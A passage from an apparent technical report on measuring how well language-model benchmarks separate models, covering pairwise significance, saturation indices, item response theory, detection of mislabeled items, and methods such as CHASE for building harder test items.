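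Before testing pairs, one can test whether the panel differs at all. Analysis of variance does this by dividing the variation between models by the variation that remains after allowing for easy and hard questions. In the MMLU-Pro data, this ratio, called F, was 4.45, and a ratio that large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times. It also provides the variance correction for models that answered the same items:

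reliability = 1 − 1/F

Here the reliability is 0.78. Ignoring that the models answered the same questions would lower F to 2.90 and the reliability to 0.66. So a range of only 5 points on a 1,500-question test can be mostly real, even though most pairs of models are too close to separate.

### The share of separable pairs

The fraction of pairs that pass such a test is a natural measure of discriminative power because it counts the differences that can be told from noise, which a spread in points does not. Sakai (2006) proposed this measure in *Evaluating evaluation metrics based on the bootstrap* for choosing between formulas that score a list of search results.

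In *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, Sakai (2007) compared scoring formulas on search results that 15 teams had submitted for the same 50 Chinese-language topics. The 15 systems make 105 pairs, and Sakai counted how many pairs each formula separated at the 1% significance level. Q-measure separated 68. nDCG separated 59 in its usual form, but only 49 with a setting that gives a relevant document the same credit anywhere in the first 100 results. Since the systems and topics were the same, the differences came from the scoring. Sakai tested each pair separately but later, in the notes to the *BOOTS* software, recommended testing all pairs together.

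*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar measure to language models. The measure, *separability with confidence*, is the share of model pairs whose 95% bootstrap intervals don't overlap. The paper also introduces Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 demanding prompts that a model selected from 200,000 that users typed into a chatbot website. For 20 leading models of the time, separability was 87.4% on Arena-Hard-Auto and 22.6% on MT-Bench, an older test of the same kind.

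Part of that difference comes from size, because MT-Bench had only 160 prompts. Intervals from 500 prompts would be about 1.8 times narrower even if the prompts were no better. Li, Chiang and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment by comparing 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones, all from another collection of real conversations. The selected prompts separated 86.7% of pairs and the random ones 75.6%, so selection helped, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

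MT-Bench also shows why a rank correlation can't replace this measure. Its ranking correlated at 0.90 with the ranking by human votes, close to Arena-Hard-Auto's 0.93, even though it could separate fewer than a quarter of the pairs.

Requiring non-overlapping intervals is stricter than requiring a significant difference. When two scores have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 3.9 standard errors, while an unpaired test needs a gap of only 2.8. On set B, the overlap rule separates five pairs, the same number as Holm's method. The counts were also close on *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of current Australian clinical policy, where 155 of 378 pairs passed the overlap rule and 154 passed paired tests with Holm's correction.

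*PRISM-VLM*, the benchmark for small image-reading models, has one of the highest shares so far. Besides asking the original question about an image, it tests whether the model can count objects, follow formatting instructions, resist pressure to change a correct answer, and so on, for seven measurements in all. *PRISM-VLM* used a paired bootstrap with 2,000 resamples on all 861 pairs of its 42 models:

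| Score | Items | Pairs separated | *PRISM-VLM* with the same number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantis | 205 | 44.0% | 81.4% |
| GQA | 496 | 57.8% | 88.3% |
| ScienceQA | 444 | 74.8% | 87.8% |
| Average accuracy on all 15 source benchmarks | 6,238 | 88.7% | 97.0% |

Across the 15 source benchmarks, the share ranged from 44% to 80%. The last column shows that *PRISM-VLM* has an advantage beyond its size, and its 97.0% falls only to 94.5% with the Bonferroni correction. The comparison is not quite fair, because *PRISM-VLM* collects several answers from a model for each item and the older benchmarks collect one, so its advantage per answer must be smaller than its advantage per item.

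Two models with nearly the same total score can still differ greatly. On *PRISM-VLM*, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 0.569 overall and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.570, but under pressure Qwen kept 89% of its correct answers and Gemini kept 31%.

### Which pairs to count

Like the range, the share of separable pairs depends on which models are in the panel. Adding a few very weak models can raise it by creating many pairs that any test can separate. AusClinBench separated 41% of all its pairs, but none of the ten pairs among the five best models available as online services. Those five scored from 82.2% (Claude Fable 5) to 92.7% (GPT-6 Astra Pro), but with about 136 questions and 378 comparisons, even that 10.5-point gap was too small to separate the two models.

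*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, therefore also reports results for neighboring pairs in the ranking and for pairs among the top five. Paired tests separated 26 of the 45 pairs of its ten models (58%), 3 of the 9 neighboring pairs, and 7 of the 10 pairs in the top five. Seven models scored between 45.4% and 51.8%, and only 2 of the 21 pairs among them were separable. BOBA's overall share is not far above AusClinBench's, but BOBA is far more useful for choosing among the best models.

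On the same data, an unpaired test would have separated only 20 of the 45 model pairs. Most benchmark builders publish only total scores, so outsiders have to use this weaker test. Publishing each model's result on each item would let them use the paired test.

### Does the order hold at a larger scale?

A statistical test can establish that one model beats another on this kind of item, but people who run benchmarks often want to predict how other models will compare. For example, a laboratory may train a small model on each of two collections of text, then train a large model on the collection that produced the higher score. This only works if large models trained on the two collections would rank in the same order as the small ones.

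Heineman and colleagues used models trained on 25 different data collections to test when small models rank the collections in the same order as large models do. They call the share of pairs ranked in the same order *decision accuracy*. The small models had 60 million to 750 million parameters and the large ones had a billion, so all of them are very small by current standards.

For each benchmark, they measured the *signal*, which is the relative dispersion of the small models' scores, and the *noise*. During training, developers save copies of a model called checkpoints. The last few checkpoints are almost the same model, but their scores still jump around. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the last 30 checkpoints of one model covered a range of 1.7 points. The noise is the standard deviation of the scores of the final checkpoints, again divided by the mean:

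signal-to-noise ratio = [(highest − lowest) / mean score] / [standard deviation over final checkpoints / mean score]

The two means roughly cancel, so the ratio largely avoids the bias toward hard benchmarks that comes from dividing a spread by the mean.

Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79, accounting for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks. This makes sense because models that are far apart can still change places if their scores jump even more, and models that are nearly level can change places even on a very steady benchmark. For example, Heineman and colleagues measured almost the same signal on CommonsenseQA (0.056) and MMLU (0.054), but the noise was 0.010 on CommonsenseQA and 0.004 on MMLU, so the ratios were about 6 and 14.

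They also used the ratio to improve benchmarks. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points over using all of them, so a smaller test can be better if the removed part is mostly noise. They suggest that a low ratio may also indicate bad questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with many labeling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because MMLU has 57 subjects and an overlap of about 7 would be expected by chance.

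Checkpoint noise differs from the sampling noise in the earlier calculations because all checkpoints answer the same questions, so their jumps don't reflect the luck of which questions are in the test. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, has enough items to make its sampling error small, but its scores vary a lot between checkpoints. Someone comparing finished models usually has no access to their checkpoints and has to rely on item-level tests and repeated runs.

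### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues needed a measure that works with public leaderboards, which rarely include item-level results. Their saturation index takes the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divides the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

index = e^(−R²)

If the five models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the uncertainty, the index falls toward 0. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation and one of at least 0.9 as very high.

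The formula divides by √n where the usual standard error divides by n, so it treats a test with 500 questions as if it had about 22. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because some benchmarks in their sample have several hundred thousand items, and the usual formula would give those almost no uncertainty. The choice has a large effect on the index, so the next table adds a version calculated with the usual formula from their published figures.

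| Benchmark | Items | Gap between 1st and 5th | Published index | Index with the usual standard error | Gap in usual standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | 8.7 |

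Across all 60 benchmarks, switching to the usual standard error formula gave a similar ranking (a correlation of 0.92) but left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category. The finding that 29 of the 60 are highly saturated therefore depends heavily on the formula, while the comparisons between kinds of benchmark depend on it less. LiveCodeBench, a programming test that regularly gets new problems, counts as highly saturated even though an ordinary test would separate its first and fifth models. On MATH-500, where the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, an ordinary test wouldn't separate the first from the fifth, although the index would be low with the usual standard error.

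Apart from age and test size, most properties in those comparisons had no clear link to saturation. More widely cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the association was no longer significant after Akhtar and colleagues accounted for age. Saturation did not differ much between multiple-choice and open-ended tests, or between tests that fill in templates and tests that don't.

The results on who wrote the items are harder to interpret because the groups differed in age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were the most saturated, but they were also the oldest on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, which is better evidence that careful human work helps. The fully synthetic benchmarks were recent and had low saturation, but this is weak evidence about direct prompting because the study groups all model-written benchmarks together, whether they came from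 a single prompt or a long process with many checks.

### How a benchmark can be saturated at 79%

LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its best models scored only about 79%, because the index depends on the gap between the top models and not on how far they are from 100%. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best score so far as the ceiling, since the real one is usually unknown. In their discussion, they describe LiveBench as stagnant rather than saturated, but the index can't distinguish the two.

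The highest achievable score can be far below 100%. If a fifth of the answer key on an open-ended test is wrong, a perfect model scores about 80%, and models at 79% have almost no room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues mention a programming example in which OpenAI found that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

If the answer key is right, the five models may be tied at 79% because the remaining questions are too hard for all of them, in which case a better model would pull ahead on the same test. They may also be tied because each model fails on different questions and their strengths cancel out in the total. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations or rule out a faulty answer key. That requires looking at which questions each model got wrong and checking the answers to the ones that every model failed.

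## Which items separate models, and what can be learned from those that do not?

To find out why models are tied at 79%, we have to look at individual items. On one item, every model that passes finishes ahead of every model that fails, so the item separates those pairs and leaves all the others level. If k of m models pass, the number of pairs it separates is:

pairs separated = k(m − k)

Twelve models make 66 pairs:

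| Models that pass | 0 or 12 | 1 or 11 | 2 or 10 | 3 or 9 | 4 or 8 | 5 or 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs separated | 0 | 11 | 20 | 27 | 32 | 35 | 36 |

If p is the pass rate k/m, then k(m − k) equals m² × p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) is the variance of a pass-or-fail result. This value changes little when p is near one half. With twelve models, an item that four pass separates 32 of the 66 pairs, and an item that six pass separates 36, which is the maximum. A test needs at least eleven items to rank twelve models without ties.

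### A benchmark in which a third of the items do most of the work

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* applied this count to its benchmark of Indian financial regulation, in which twelve models each answered all 406 items written by a specialist. The last column shows the share of the total separation that each group of items provides. Its two middle values follow from the published averages.

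| Models that pass | Items | Share of items | Share of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 148 | 36.5% | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 72 | 17.7% | about 13% |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 12.8% | about 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 33.0% | 68.9% |

All twelve models passed 143 of the 148 items in the first row, and none passed the other five. Deleting these 148 items would multiply every gap between models by 406/258, so a lead of 5 points would become almost 8. But the better model would still be ahead by the same number of questions, so the evidence that it is better would be no stronger. The deleted items might also separate a different set of models, and they still help check whether a model reaches a required level.

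The specialist's difficulty ratings, which reflected how many reasoning steps an item needed, predicted the models' accuracy poorly. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to medium to hard items for only three of the twelve models.

The count also ignores which model in a pair does better. On average, a pair of the twelve models disagreed on 22.9% of the items, or about 93, but their total scores differed by only 5.3 points, or about 21 items. In a typical pair, the higher-scoring model did better on about 57 of the items they disagreed on and worse on about 36.

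Some of the disagreements come from the strict text matching described earlier, not from financial reasoning. On three of the four question types, strict matching marked 99 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's answers wrong, and a judge model later accepted 93 of them.

### Whether the right models pass

The *item–total correlation*, between passing an item and the score on the whole test, takes direction into account. Leaving the item itself out of the score, which gives the item–rest correlation, prevents it from being correlated with itself. For a pass-or-fail item, the formula is:

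r = (M₁ − M₀)/σ × √(p(1 − p))

M₁ is the average score of the models that pass the item, M₀ is the average score of those that fail it, and σ is the standard deviation of all the scores. The formula therefore depends on both the variance from the pair count and whether the better models pass.

The next table uses twelve hypothetical models that score 40%, 45%, 50% and so on up to 95% on the rest of a test. The first three items in the table each separate 36 pairs of models, but they are not equally useful.

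| Models that pass | Pairs in the right order | Pairs in the wrong order | Item–rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best six | 36 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Every second model, starting with the best | 21 | 15 | 0.14 |
| The worst six | 0 | 36 | −0.87 |
| All but the worst | 11 | 0 | 0.48 |

Adding the third item to a test would cancel the first item's contribution to the ranking. The fourth item separates fewer than a third as many pairs as the second, but it contributes more to the ranking because every pair it separates is in the right order.

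*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows why the correlation should be positive on a sound test. If the total score captures everything the test reveals about a model's ability, then all the items must depend on a single ability, and a more able model must have a better chance on every item. Models that pass one item are therefore more likely to pass the others and to have a higher total. A clearly negative correlation means that at least one of these conditions fails for the item.

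### Negative discrimination and wrong labels

The likely cause is a wrong label, as in the earlier example of the flawed plan labeled "sound". On a yes-or-no item, a wrong label turns a pass rate of P into 1 − P, so a pass rate that should rise with ability falls instead.

Truong and colleagues used correlations of this kind to pick out suspicious questions in nine benchmarks. Experts found evident flaws in up to 84% of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this method found more of the known flawed questions than looking for items on which models disagreed. DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after a revision removed the flawed questions.

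In a larger study, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) compared several ways of finding wrong labels. They collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, then fitted two curves to each item. In the first curve, a very strong model almost always agrees with the label, and in the second it almost never does. The better the second curve fits compared with the first, the more suspect the item's label.

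| Method | Wrong labels among the 100 most suspicious items | Among the 200 most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two curves | 98% | 95% |
| Lowest item–rest correlation | 98% | 88% |
| Lowest discrimination in a two-parameter model | 95% | 72.5% |

The simple correlation did as well as the more elaborate method for the first hundred items, so a builder with time to check only a few dozen doesn't need the latter. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5.4 marked labels as wrong by combining the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a mistake, the method flags a correctly labeled item and the check wrongly confirms that the label is an error.

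Some of the bad labels came from deliberate flaws. In RM-Bench, a model chooses the better of two answers, one of which contains a flaw the builders added. In some items, they also made the sound answer very short and the flawed one detailed, so the flawed answer could be more useful. The label still marked the sound answer as better.

Items with wrong labels can also provide evidence about how a model was trained. One reward model (a model trained to score answers) agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have seen the benchmark's data in training or that its developers tuned it too closely to such tests.

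Correlations can't flag an item that every model fails, because its scores have no variance. Such items need a separate check, since a label that every model disagrees with may be wrong. Vendrow and colleagues inspected every question that at least one of their models got wrong. On four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, flawed questions were more common than the errors that developers reported for their best models. This check takes little work when models score near the ceiling, because there are few failures to read.

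### An item as a curve

Item response theory describes each item by a curve instead of a correlation. Its *two-parameter model* is the same logistic formula that Ho and colleagues used for whole benchmarks, now applied to a single item:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a, the steepness of the curve, is its discrimination. At the midpoint the slope is a/4. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) gives the slope as a(1 − c)/4 for an item that a model can guess with probability c, so the curve of a yes-or-no item rises only half as steeply.

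The *information* in an item measures how much it helps pin down a model's ability:

I(θ) = a² × P(1 − P)

This is the variance from the pair count multiplied by the square of the discrimination. The total information is the sum over the items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of that total.

Nearly every model above a certain level notices when an experiment plan has no control group, but another plan may have a subtle flaw that even strong models often miss.

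| Plan | a | b | Pass rate at θ = 2.5 | Pass rate at θ = 3.5 | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control group | 3 | 0 | 99.94% | 99.997% | 2.25 | 0.0011 |
| Subtle flaw | 1 | 3 | 38% | 62% | 0.045 | 0.25 |

The first plan has three times the discrimination of the second, subtle plan. It provides 50 times as much information about a model of ability 0, but the subtle plan provides about 225 times as much about a model of ability 3. A hundred plans like the subtle one would measure that stronger model's ability with a standard error of 0.2. A hundred like the first would give a standard error of 3, which is too large to separate two models one unit apart.

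### High discrimination can be useless among strong models

The same thing happens on real benchmarks. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated item curves for 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, using the answers of eight models that were strong at the time and four weak ones. Their method, PSN-IRT, uses a neural network to estimate four numbers for each item: its difficulty, its discrimination, the chance of a lucky guess, and the highest pass rate an excellent model could reach.

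GSM8K had the second-highest average discrimination of the 11 benchmarks but the lowest average information. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the lowest discrimination and the highest information. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0 on the ability scale, while the best models were well above 3, so most items were too easy to separate those models.

Zhou and colleagues then chose small sets of items in several ways. They compared the resulting model rankings with a reference ranking from two websites where people vote on models' answers. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. The standard deviations below are the square roots of the published variances.

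| Items used | Standard deviation, all models | τ, all models | Standard deviation, strong models | τ, strong models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 20.8 points | 0.64 | 3.2 points | 0.24 |
| 1,000 at random | 20.1 | 0.64 | 3.0 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 with the highest discrimination | 42.5 | 0.60 | under 1 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 with the most information | 6.2 | 0.69 | 5.5 | 0.90 |

Choosing items by discrimination doubled the spread across the whole panel but nearly eliminated it among the strong models. A builder who looked only at the first column would have picked the worst set for comparing strong models. Choosing by information reduced the overall spread by more than two thirds but gave the best ranking of the strong models.

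The values of τ are consistent with a comparison of seven strong models, which gives 21 pairs. A τ of 0.90 would then mean that 20 pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 13 for the full collection. A random order of seven models would agree this well only about once in 700 times, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. Still, this is one panel of seven old models, and people also vote for qualities that a science or mathematics test isn't meant to measure.

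### Reproducing a long test with a short one

*MetaEval* (Wang, Wu and colleagues) estimated discrimination from a much larger panel of 213 models, using both the option each model chose on multiple-choice questions and whether it was correct. Its statistical model assumes that a language model either knows the answer to an item or doesn't. The discrimination d measures how much more plausible knowing the answer makes the correct option. If four options seem equally plausible to a model that doesn't know the answer, it picks the correct one 25% of the time. A model that knows the answer picks it 71% of the time when d = 2, but only 11% of the time when d = −1. A wrong label might produce a negative d like this.

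Wang and colleagues sorted the items of five benchmarks into five groups by discrimination. The most discriminating group ranked the models much as the full benchmark did, with an average correlation of 0.90. Three benchmarks had many items with negative discrimination: GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning). The ranking from the lowest group correlated negatively with the overall ranking. On GPQA, this group also had an unusually wide spread of scores, so its items separated the models well but in the wrong order.

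The researchers also used the estimates to shorten the tests. With 300 items from MMLU-Pro, 2.5% of the total, they predicted the full scores of models left out of the fitting with an average error of 1.2 points. Across the five benchmarks, the average error was 2.3 points. The short tests are useful for a quick first estimate of a model's score, but too imprecise to separate models a point apart. Because they are meant to reproduce the full score, accurate short tests also reproduce the effects of wrong labels in the full test.

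Adaptive tests can be shorter still. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the item with the most information at that level. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted item curves to the answers of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. On several of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items recovered the full score.

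### Many items and few models

These methods come from exams, where thousands of students may answer the same fifty questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues warn that AI benchmarks often don't fit the conditions the methods were made for, because they typically have fewer test-takers and far more items, and because the models' abilities may fall into clusters instead of spreading out smoothly. In OpenEval, a public archive of 10.7 million answers described in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252.

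With twelve models, an item–rest correlation has to be beyond about ±0.58 to be significant at the 5% level. Among 1,000 items unrelated to ability, about 25 would fall below −0.58 by chance and would look mislabeled. With 213 models, the threshold drops to about ±0.13. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found in simulations that the uncertainty of item parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of test-takers, so halving it takes four times as many models.

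PSN-IRT estimates four parameters for each item from only twelve right-or-wrong answers, one from each model. Zhou and colleagues tested its stability by refitting it on random subsets of the items, and the new discrimination values correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.82. Every refit used the same twelve models, so this check doesn't show whether the estimates would hold for a different set of models. The overall pattern of highly discriminating but easy items is more trustworthy than the estimated curve for any one item.

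Related models make the panel effectively smaller. If ten of the twelve are versions of one original model, they will tend to fail the same items, and an item that family happens to fail may seem to separate strong models from weak ones. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing models whose right-or-wrong patterns had pairwise correlations below 0.8.

Even a well-fitted item response model changes what a score means. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two language models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. Anyone who publishes ability estimates for a benchmark should therefore publish plain accuracy too.

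### How many different abilities the items measure

Item–total correlations and the two-parameter model assume that one ability explains most of the results. If a benchmark of experiment plans includes a few that require knowledge of plant diseases, those items may correlate weakly with the total even though their labels are right. Dropping every such item makes the test more consistent but narrower.

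You can't tell from the pair count how many abilities are involved. Suppose that on each of two tests, exactly two of four models, A to D, pass each item. Every item then separates four of the six pairs of models, so the pair count is the same for both tests. On the first test, A and B pass everything and C and D fail everything. On the second, each of the six pairs passes a sixth of the items. The first test makes the same distinction on every item, while the second makes three independent ones: AB against CD, AC against BD, and AD against BC. Total scores on the second test don't show any of these distinctions, because every model gets 50%.

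Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure this difference with the *effective dimensionality* of a benchmark. They make a table of which models passed which items, subtract each item's average pass rate, and use a standard matrix decomposition to split the remaining variation into independent patterns. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the shares of the variation that the patterns explain, then:

effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

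The first of the two imaginary tests has a value of 1 and the second a value of 3. If one pattern explains 80% of the variation and two others explain 10% each, the value is about 1.5.

Across 22 benchmarks, the values ranged from 1.2 to 33, and the number of topics a benchmark covered did not predict its value well. A benchmark of function calling, in which models operate software tools, lists 20 categories but had a value of only 1.5. The six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, behaved like fewer than two independent measurements. Two of them, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so averaging all six effectively counts the same thing twice.

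A high value isn't always good, because noise raises it too. Random results for 500 items and 134 models would have a value of about 106, while the real results for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test of that size, had a value of 7.9. One version of BigCodeBench, another programming test, had a value of 29, but only eight or nine of its patterns were stronger than chance would produce. A benchmark meant to measure one ability should have a low value.

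The value also depends on which models are in the panel. In a selected group of 188 models, scores on MATH and MuSR had a correlation of −0.64, but across all 4,576 models the correlation was about +0.50. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, since larger models tend to do better on both.

### What the solutions to easy items reveal

Models that all pass an item may still solve it differently. One model might find the uneven sunlight at once, while another lists six possible objections before settling on the right one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether such differences predict how models will do on harder items.

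The researchers grouped models by half-year of release. For each period, an item counted as saturated if the three best models of the previous period had all solved it. The prediction methods received only transcripts of correct solutions to these items, including the models' reasoning and tool use, and predicted each new model's ability on the remaining items, as measured with item response theory. Four kinds of method calibrated their predictions on the older models, whose abilities were known.

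| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Give every new model the average ability of the older ones | 1.37 |
| Score each transcript on its own | 1.01 |
| Compare numerical representations of the text | 1.01 |
| Use simple features such as length | 0.86 |
| Have a language model compare transcripts in pairs | 0.26 |

A squared error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical miss of about half a unit of ability, compared with 1.2 units for the baseline in the first row. That baseline is easy to beat because it predicts no improvement over the models of the previous half-year. A forecast that allowed for the usual rate of progress would be harder to beat.

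Pairwise comparison worked best in coding and cybersecurity, the only two fields where its advantage over the baseline was statistically significant. Companies often don't release their models' full reasoning, and hiding it raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62. Even with reasoning hidden for every model, the comparisons beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

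In early 2025, the method underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its calibration reflected what good solutions from older models looked like, and the new models' solutions were different. Transcripts can therefore supplement a saturated benchmark, but they are least reliable when a new kind of model appears, which is when a developer would most want a warning.

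### Passing once and passing every time

Repeating easy items is another way to get more from them, as the earlier results from Humanity's First Exam suggest. Kelly and colleagues gave each model six tries at every question and used the results to calculate its chance of being right four times in a row. If a model gets c of the six tries right, that chance is the number of ways to choose four correct tries divided by the number of ways to choose any four:

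C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

If all six tries are correct, the chance is 1. One mistake lowers it to 5/15, or one third, although the ordinary score for that question falls only to 83%. The strictest score, in the last column below, is the product of the chances for a question's four variants.

| Model | One try | At least once in four tries | Four times out of four | All four variants, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
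| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

These five models score 96% to 98% on one try and average 85.8% on the strictest score. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon grows from 2.2 points, just inside the combined margin of error, to 11.9 points, which is outside it.

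The columns also show different kinds of failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost equal, so it fails nearly the same questions every time. GPT-6.2 Sol solves slightly more questions at least once but is less consistent, although these differences are small compared with the margins of error. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest score came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

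The scores probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. None of the 18 tested models was in that panel, so the separation between them isn't a direct result of choosing questions they had failed. Individual human raters got about 9% of the final set's original questions wrong, and the study didn't measure how consistent people are across repeats and variants.

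A model that failed one variant was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others, which suggests it didn't simply lack the ability the four variants share. But different models often failed the same variant. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 failed tries. Reviewers had checked that all four variants followed the same logic and had clear answers.

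## How can harder test items be built without relying on a single prompt?

When a benchmark builder prompts a model directly for test items, nothing catches the model's mistakes along the way. The builder can instead assemble a hard problem from easy steps and get the right answer from those steps. Another method is to plant a small fault in sound work and use a record of the edit as the answer. A builder can also collect naturally occurring faults and take the answer from people who judged each case afterwards.

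### Building a hard problem from easy steps

*How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2025) presents CHASE, a method that assembles problems from easy steps to test arithmetic, reading and programming.

The arithmetic test starts from a school word problem with a known answer. Suppose Jack ends up with 4 pens. The generator, GPT-4o-mini, writes a continuation that depends on this answer without stating it, such as "Jill has three times as many pens as Jack has now. How many pens does Jill have?" The new answer is 12. Two other models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, solve the new step separately. If either gets a different answer from the generator, the system discards the step and tries again. The finished problems take two to eight steps to solve.

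CHASE filters the individual steps of building a problem, which are meant to be easy, so it doesn't discard hard problems as a filter on finished problems would. A finished problem can still be too hard for every model that helped make it.

Small differences in reliability grow with the number of steps. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are unrelated, it solves about 85% (0.98⁸) of the eight-step problems. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 66%, so a 3-point gap on single steps becomes a 19-point gap. Wrong labels build up in the same way. If the checks miss an error in 1% of the added steps, about 7% of the problems with seven added steps will have a wrong answer.

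The reading test hides an answer in a pile of documents. GPT-4o invents a person with a question, such as a student in New York who wants to know how to refuse a rent increase, and writes an answer with several points. It also writes similar questions, such as how to raise the rent for a subtenant, whose answers look relevant but aren't. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, checks the distracting points from these answers one at a time and discards any that would help answer the real question. GPT-4o then spreads all the points over long documents, and the verifier confirms that they contain the full answer and no other relevant information. To pass, a model must give every point in the answer and leave out the distracting ones.

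For the programming test, the generator writes many small Python functions and then a larger one that uses at least four of them. The tested model has to write the larger function from a description, using a collection of files that also contains 100 irrelevant functions. This test has the most reliable labels of the three, because the system runs the generator's solution against a test program and drops the item if the solution fails. The verifier also tries to write the function from the description, which shows whether the description contains enough information.

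Patel and colleagues compared CHASE with simpler prompting. For arithmetic, they adapted Evol-Instruct, in which a model rewrites existing problems to make them more complex. For reading, they gave GPT-4o examples from their own test and asked it for more. In every test, they discarded some of the items a model had already solved, in the same proportion for CHASE and the simpler method. The scores are from early 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all three models in the table.

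| Model | Reading: prompted → CHASE | Arithmetic: prompted → CHASE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81 → 63.2 | 85.7 → 65.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78 → 55.3 | 88.9 → 59.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 → 36.1 | 82.5 → 64.2 |
| *Range* | *8 → 27.1* | *6.4 → 5.6* |

CHASE lowered the average score by more than 20 points on both tests, but only the reading test separated the three models better. On the arithmetic test, the models' scores fell by different amounts and their ranking changed, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores stayed about the same.

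The arithmetic comparison is weak evidence either way because the prompted test was small. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 problems with Evol-Instruct and found errors in 34 of them, including ambiguous wording and wrong answers. The three published scores fit a test of 63 problems, so Patel and colleagues probably excluded the faulty ones. On 63 problems, a range of 6.4 points is a difference of four answers. They relied on models to check most of the CHASE items and expect some of the items to be ambiguous or have a wrong answer too.

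The longer arithmetic problems do separate models when the panel includes weaker ones. Scores on the CHASE version ranged from 21.6% to 65.4% across 15 models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2%, although small models of that period scored 85% to 90% on the old tests that supplied the starting problems. The programming test was too hard for seven of the 15 models, which solved 5.2% or fewer of the problems in each of its two parts, so their scores bunched at the bottom.

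### Changing one detail in a sound plan

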